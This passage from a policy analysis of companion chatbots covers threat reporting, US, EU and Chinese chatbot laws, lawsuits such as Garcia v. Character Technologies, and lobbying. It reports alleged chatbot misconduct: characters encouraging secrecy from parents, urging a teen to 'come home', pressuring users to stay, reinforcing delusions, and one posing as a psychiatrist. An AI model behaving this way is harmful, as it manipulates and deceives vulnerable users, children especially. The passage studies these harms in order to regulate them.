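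Users may also stop confiding if they expect to be reported. Someone who has frightened himself by imagining his brother's death could benefit from a companion that asks what happened, suggests leaving the house for the night and helps him call a friend. If he expects a report, he may say nothing or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Some evidence of this problem comes from therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that had adopted different duty-to-warn laws at different times, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory ones raised homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that patients kept quiet or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is a reason to be cautious about mandatory reporting, but it isn't proof of harm, because states that pass such laws may differ in other ways and the effect seems large for a rule that touches so few people.

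Chail's case supports both sides. He told Sarai everything, partly because he trusted the chatbot to accept him, and a warning that it might report him could have silenced him. But nobody acted on what he revealed, and it would be reckless to rely on an attacker remembering one kind sentence at the last moment.

An operator can avoid much of the conflict if it has options besides staying silent and calling the police. It can set a low threshold for having a person read the conversation, and a slightly higher one for restricting dangerous help and trying to calm the user. If the user is a child, it can also tell a parent, unless the parent is the target or part of the danger. It can reserve police referrals for users who name a victim or take practical steps towards violence, and for those whose threats persist for weeks, even if they give no date. Tumbler Ridge suggests also referring anyone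 the company bans for planning violence. Reviewers who decide not to tell the police about such a ban should have to record why.

The operator should explain its rules for alerting the police before the user confides anything, in a sentence inside the app as well as in the privacy policy. Some people will say less as a result, but otherwise the operator would be falsely promising them secrecy.

### What the law requires

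At the time of the Tumbler Ridge attack, neither Canadian nor American law required OpenAI to report the account, as Van Dort explains. Canada's privacy law lets organisations disclose personal information in an emergency. The American Stored Communications Act generally forbids communication services from giving customers' data to the government, but it lets them disclose messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

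The European Union goes further. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store content for users, to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. OpenAI publishes reports under the Act, but that doesn't settle whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content. The article also applies only once a company becomes aware of information suggesting such a crime.

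Van Dort proposes that American lawmakers extend the existing reporting system for child sexual abuse material to cover serious threats. Companies that learn of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The largest companies face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to report, and more for repeated violations. Under her proposal, companies would report serious threats to a similar tip line, and independent experts would decide which ones the police should see.

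This would take a difficult decision away from companies that have a commercial interest in it. A central body could also notice when a person banned from one chatbot was using another, and could learn over time which warning signs mattered. But fines for failing to report would encourage companies to report anything doubtful. OpenAI alone sent the child-protection clearing house 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its page *Trust & transparency*. Software can often recognise a known illegal image with near certainty, while a threat depends on context, so experts receiving threats in such numbers would have to read much more material and judge it on much weaker evidence.

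The child-protection law also doesn't require companies to look for the material. If lawmakers copied that feature, the duty would fall mostly on companies that already monitor their users. A small companion app that never checked its conversations would rarely learn of a threat to report, even if a user named his target eight days in advance.

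## Meeting the law and answering lawsuits

Few laws require an operator to report a threat against a stranger, but a growing number govern how its chatbot treats users. Legislators in 34 US states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to JCOTS. An operator has to work out which of these laws cover its product and what features they require. It also has to prepare for lawsuits, most of which are based on much older law.

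### Which products count as companions

In May 2025, New York passed the first American law written specifically for chatbots. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. To fit the definition, a system must remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Replika clearly fits the definition. ChatGPT remembers its users and discusses their lives, but OpenAI could argue that it didn't design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship.

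California's test is broader than New York's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers any chatbot with human-like replies that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations or productivity, so an assistant that both drafts emails and comforts its user doesn't qualify. Since most people who seek a chatbot's company use a general-purpose assistant, New York's law may miss most of the use that worries legislators. California's may cover too much, such as a language-tutoring bot that remembers its pupils and asks about their weekends.

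Washington and Oregon followed in March 2026 with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). California then passed a second law, SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September.

| Law | In force | Products | Penalties and damages |
|---|---|---|---|
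| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | Up to $15,000 a day, in cases brought by the attorney general |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 | The same chatbots, mainly where the operator admits children | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one, and private suits for actual harm |
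| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Chatbots much like those in California's definition | Private suits in which the court may increase damages up to threefold, capped at $25,000 |
| European Union AI Act | Ban on manipulation from 2 February 2025, disclosure from 2 August 2026 | AI systems in general | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for manipulation, and €15 million or 3% for non-disclosure |

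Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* gives the starting date of New York's law, and Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law* describes the damages under Washington's. New York's maximum penalty is about $5.5 million for a full year of violations, which a large company could easily afford. Under Adam's Law, a single negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million.

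### Saying that it is a machine

New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction that the user isn't talking to a human, though this need not be given more than once a day. The notice must be repeated every three hours if the conversation continues. For adults, SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. The EU's AI Act similarly makes providers tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

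Telling users that a companion is a machine is the easiest duty to meet, and probably the least useful against emotional dependence. Many users become attached to companions they know are machines. A reminder that appears after three hours also never reaches someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening. The notice is more useful against particular deceptions, such as a character that claims to be a qualified therapist, but only if the character doesn't contradict it in the next message.

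### Handling a crisis and reporting on it

New York and California both forbid operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must refer those users to a crisis service. California's must also prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the operator must publish the details.

From 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they made. The number of referrals is hard to interpret, since a rise could mean more distressed users, better detection or more false alarms. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft also required operators to report how often the chatbot itself had brought up suicide. That figure would have been more useful because it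 measures something the chatbot did wrong.

Adam's Law adds a further step for children. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that decides a child poses a credible and imminent threat to himself must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text lets them offer the crisis line instead.

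Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent, where practicable, and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Lawyers for families will want those records, which until now they have often had to obtain through lawsuits.

### Protecting children

SB 243 protects users only if the operator knows that they are minors, which gives operators a reason not to find out. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that California's new law removes this incentive. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. California's proposed regulations on age checks would not accept a self-reported birth date.

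If an operator admits children, it must turn off push notifications and memory between conversations by default. It must also limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent can relax these settings, although a looser rule on memory applies to 16- and 17-year-olds if the operator has effective safeguards. The law doesn't count information needed for a child's safety as memory, so with memory off, an operator can still keep a note that a child talked about dying, but not the name of his favourite band.

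Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must also assess the risks to children and document how it has reduced them. Independent auditors will check compliance, starting by 2029. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. This probably exempts nearly all dedicated companion apps until then, so the early audits will mainly cover companies that make general-purpose assistants.

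On 1 January 2027 Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including break reminders and measures against sexually explicit material, but the replacements don't apply until 1 July. Read literally, the two laws together require neither protection for those six months. An operator would be foolish to drop them, because older laws on negligence and obscenity still apply.

Adam's Law also changes what an injured child can claim. SB 243 guarantees at least $1,000 for each violation that injures someone, but Adam's Law compensates only actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. A family with a severe case loses little, but someone with a minor complaint may not find a lawyer to take it.

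### Avoiding manipulative design

The newest state laws regulate the companion's behaviour more directly. Washington limits "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors, which include building romantic bonds and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to a child that it has emotions, expressing romantic interest in the child, flattering the child excessively or discouraging breaks. The measures must also address companions telling children to hide their use from their parents, as characters did in ParentsTogether Action's test.

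None of these limits protects adults. California's SB 243 does not address a companion chatbot that pleads with a 30-year-old not to leave, even though the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues tested adults and found that pressure to stay worked on them.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques, including those aimed at adults, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In the farewell experiment, pressure kept people chatting for an extra minute or so, which a regulator would struggle to call significant harm. The Act separately prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, but it is unclear whether loneliness counts as a social situation.

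In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published more intrusive draft rules for services that simulate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and barred them from obstructing a user who wanted to leave. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Services with at least a million registered users, or 100,000 active each month, needed a security assessment. Such drafts often change, so an operator with Chinese users has to work from the final wording.

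The Chinese draft would have protected lonely adults better than any of the American laws above. It would also have given the state more control over private conversations, because it forbade content that endangered national security or spread rumours. A democratic legislature could copy the right to an easy exit without those restrictions. JCOTS recommends an easy-exit rule for users of every age.

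### How older law reaches a chatbot

Most lawsuits do not depend on the new statutes. Families usually sue for both product liability and negligence. In a product liability claim, they argue that the chatbot had a dangerous design or that its maker failed to warn of a known danger. Many American courts ask whether a safer design was practical. The companion app Flourish is useful evidence that it was practical to design a chatbot that doesn't emotionally pressure users when they say goodbye.

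A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct, including whether it took reasonable care once it knew of a danger, so test results can help or hurt the company in court. If a company finds that its chatbot encourages self-harm and releases it anyway, the test report becomes evidence against the company. Skipping tests is also risky, because failing to look for an obvious danger can be negligent.

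State attorneys general often prefer to sue over deceptive marketing. They need to show that the company misled consumers about its product, but not that a chatbot caused a particular death. An advertisement that promises a safe service for teenagers is also easier to judge than thousands of pages of conversation, and the Constitution gives false advertising little protection.

One of companies' two main defences is that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, or at least the user's right to receive them. Claimants reply that they object to the product's design. This reply works well for alleged defects such as a missing age check or an alert that never reaches a person, but less well for a tendency to express love, because that tendency does harm only through the chatbot's words.

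The other defence is causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act, for which others are usually not liable, though they make exceptions. Population studies will seldom settle the matter for one family. Suppose that using a companion multiplied the risk of suicide by R. The share of deaths among users that would not otherwise have happened is roughly

(R − 1) / R

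Someone who sues must usually show that the product more likely than not contributed decisively to the harm, so such a study would be enough by itself only if it found R above 2. If companions raised the risk by 20%, they would account for about 17% of suicides among their users. That would be a serious public health problem, but a family usually could not win on that evidence alone. Transcripts of the user's own conversations therefore matter more in court.

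### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's operator, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that the character had drawn him into sexual conversations and, moments before his death, urged him to come home to it. She included Google because the founders had worked there and Google had licensed the company's technology.

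Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let most of the other claims continue. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, though she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also decided that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

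The ruling encouraged other families to sue, but many summaries overstate its scope. The judge assumed, as courts do at this stage, that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She left the free-speech defence open, and her decision doesn't bind other courts.

In January 2026, before a trial could test causation, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. They didn't disclose the terms. Garcia's family avoided years of appeals, and later claimants still have no verdict to rely on.

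In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits and leaves claimants competing with other creditors for the remaining money. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to the technology at $20 million and is hiring many of the staff. A companion's technology can therefore remain in use after the company sued over it is gone.

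### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT led ordinary consumers to believe it had clinical expertise. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, suggests that even if Florida loses, other claimants can use the suit as a model and legislators can see from it which features they might ban.

Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states used the same outside lawyers and that their complaints share long identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. Their examples of false reassurance include the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its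 app, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

The states also say that ChatGPT gained users' trust by being agreeable and imitating compassion, then misused that trust. They allege that it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona claims that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities. Several suits also allege that OpenAI unlawfully collected children's data.

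*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. They also want to restrict OpenAI's work on models that can improve themselves, though that work has little to do with what a chatbot told a teenager. A judge may find it much easier to order a company to correct an advertisement than to supervise AI research.

OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of carelessness, but a charge of deception depends on whether OpenAI described those protections accurately. Judges in nine states will consider similar allegations and may reach different conclusions. If running a separate version for one state proved impractical, OpenAI could win in Kansas and still have to change its product for everyone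 after losing in Iowa.

States have sued Character.AI as well. Kentucky alleged in January 2026 that the company used deceptive and addictive design to get minors hooked. In May, Pennsylvania's medical authorities sued over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Pennsylvania's case avoids most disputes about psychological harm because the state's rules on who may practise medicine apply whether or not a patient gets hurt.

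### The Federal Trade Commission and Italy

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test companions for safety, limit children's use and inform users and parents of the risks. JCOTS lists the recipients as Alphabet, Character, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and SpaceXAI, then called xAI. The orders are part of a study, so receiving one is not an accusation. The list includes the owners of several assistants and social networks but not Luka, which operates Replika. This suggests that the FTC cared more about how many children a product reached than about whether its maker called it a companion.

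Italy's regulator had already issued an order against Luka under European data protection law in February 2023, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had explained that use poorly and had not checked users' ages. The regulator did not have to prove that Replika harmed anyone's mental health. Regulators across the EU can take the same approach, because a companion can't work without collecting intimate information. But this approach corrects how companies handle data, so an operator with excellent privacy notices could still run a manipulative companion.

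### What companies changed under pressure

Several of the best-known safety measures arrived soon after a lawsuit or an order.

| Pressure | What the company did next |
|---|---|
| Italy's order to Luka, February 2023 | Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika the same month, then restored it for earlier users |
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Character.AI announced crisis notices and changes for minors the same day |
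| The Raines' lawsuit, August 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls in September |
| FTC orders, new lawsuits and a Senate bill to ban companions for minors, September and October 2025 | Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s, one day after senators introduced the bill |

These dates fall close together so often that it is hard to believe the pressure had no effect, though they don't prove that it caused each change. Character.AI must have started work on its crisis notice before Garcia filed her suit, because such a notice takes more than a day to build. But a company can delay a finished feature for months if it might reduce use, and the threat of bad publicity makes delay riskier.

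Lawsuits seem to push companies to add visible features more than to show whether those features work. A company that is being sued can announce parental controls within weeks, but it has less reason to publish how many parents turned them on. The risk assessments and audits in Adam's Law could supply some of this evidence, though the public will see only summaries of the audits.

### What companies lobbied for

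McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports for NPR that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Legislators added exemptions for smart speakers and video games to SB 243, for example, at the industry's request, according to JCOTS, and many advocacy groups then withdrew their support. The enacted version also lacks the regular independent audits that the earlier draft required. Newsom signed it in October 2025 but did not sign a stricter bill that child advocates preferred (CalMatters, 2025).

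Some exemptions matter much more than others. SB 243 exempts a game character only if it can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sex or anything outside the game, so people are unlikely to confide in it. An exemption for products marketed as productivity tools could do far more damage, because people do confide in those products.

Companies sometimes support regulation. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed an early version of Adam's Law unless legislators amended it (CalChamber, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026), but OpenAI supported the final law, saying that it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer, explains that companies that pay for safeguards want their competitors to bear the same cost (quoted in Hutchinson, *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, 2026). OpenAI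 also already had parental controls and linked accounts, so it had less to build than a small rival. A large company's support is therefore weak evidence that a law is demanding, though this doesn't make the law a bad one.

A federal law could still override state laws. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require disclosures and crisis referrals for minors but prevent states from passing laws on the same matters. No federal chatbot bill had become law by August 2026, although the House had passed one that included break reminders and crisis resources for minors.

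### Whether the rules go too far

Free speech is the objection most likely to reach a court. A law that stops a companion from expressing romantic interest restricts speech because of its content, and American judges distrust such laws even when they protect children. JCOTS notes that the First Amendment also protects the right to listen, but says it is too early to tell whether anyone will challenge the state laws on these grounds. Rules about notifications, session lengths and honest advertising are easier to defend because they don't depend on the ideas in a conversation.

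According to Nelson Mullins, a federal executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds. The order exempted child-safety laws, and JCOTS says that several states focused on minors for that reason. This helps explain why American rules protect adults so little. The evidence doesn't justify protecting them less, since adults have also reported delusions and dependence, and Jonathan Gavalas was 36.

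Privacy is a stronger objection to laws that require operators to determine every user's age. An adult who wants to talk anonymously about an abusive husband may first have to scan her face or show identification. Operators in California can avoid this by treating every user as a child, but that would switch off the companion's memory for a widow who talks to it every evening. Age signals from a phone's operating system are less intrusive because they reveal only an age bracket.

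The rules could also take support away from people who need it. Adam's Law requires operators to prevent a companion from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. A nervous company might respond by making the chatbot change the subject whenever a teenager mentions feeling sad. The law doesn't require that, and it expressly allows information about abuse, neglect and bullying. A teenager whose parents are hostile or absent will also be stuck with the strictest settings, because only parents can change them. The size of this loss is unknown because the trials left out schoolchildren.

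### Whether they go far enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that companies still have no federal duty to test whether a chatbot is safe for children before releasing it. It wants Congress to require published safety evaluations and impose a duty of care, which would make companies take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It points out that companies can quietly abandon voluntary measures that drive users away.

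A general duty would adapt to new products better than a list of forbidden phrases. Adam's Law bars companions from claiming to have emotions, but a designer might still invent a way to make a child feel guilty that the law's list doesn't cover. But under a general duty, a small company would have little idea what "reasonable" care required until courts had decided several cases, and a cautious lawyer might recommend refusing emotional conversations altogether. A duty of care with a short list of banned practices would give operators more guidance than either would alone.

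Enforcement may matter more than a law's wording. JCOTS warns that attorneys general have too few staff and that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee AI companies. Private lawsuits help, but a family usually sues only after something terrible has happened. The law also barely applies to a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs a companion at home, where no company operates the service.

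The best new rule for adult users would probably be a ban on emotional pressure when someone tries to leave or cancel. Researchers can test for such pressure, and operators can comply cheaply. Adults could still choose a romantic companion and talk to it for as long as they liked.

### A separate body of rules for weapons and cybercrime

Even small apps must follow the rules on emotional harm, including what to do when a child has talked for an hour, but the rules on weapons and hacking mostly apply to a handful of companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the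 RAISE Act, in December 2025.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

Regulating developers makes sense for biological weapons, because the dangerous ability comes from the model and only a few companies can build the most capable models. An app operator can't give a model a virologist's knowledge by writing a persona, but it can download a smaller model and train away the refusals, and these laws generally don't cover a company that does so. The operator of a romantic companion chatbot may therefore have to follow detailed rules about flattery without being specifically required to test whether the chatbot explains how to make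 a poison.

Neither set of rules fully covers ordinary violence. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only through certain means, such as a biological weapon. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge had too few victims to meet this definition. Adam's Law requires operators to prevent a companion from encouraging a child to hurt others, but a chatbot can give a boy the address of a gun shop without encouraging him to hurt anyone. The law's risk assessment also covers only harm to the child.

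Victims can still sue for negligence, as families in Tumbler Ridge have. Legislators could act before harm occurs by requiring existing suicide crisis protocols to also cover users who threaten other people, an option JCOTS has put to Virginia's lawmakers. Operators could reuse much of their work on suicide, which already requires software to detect dangerous messages and a way to respond.
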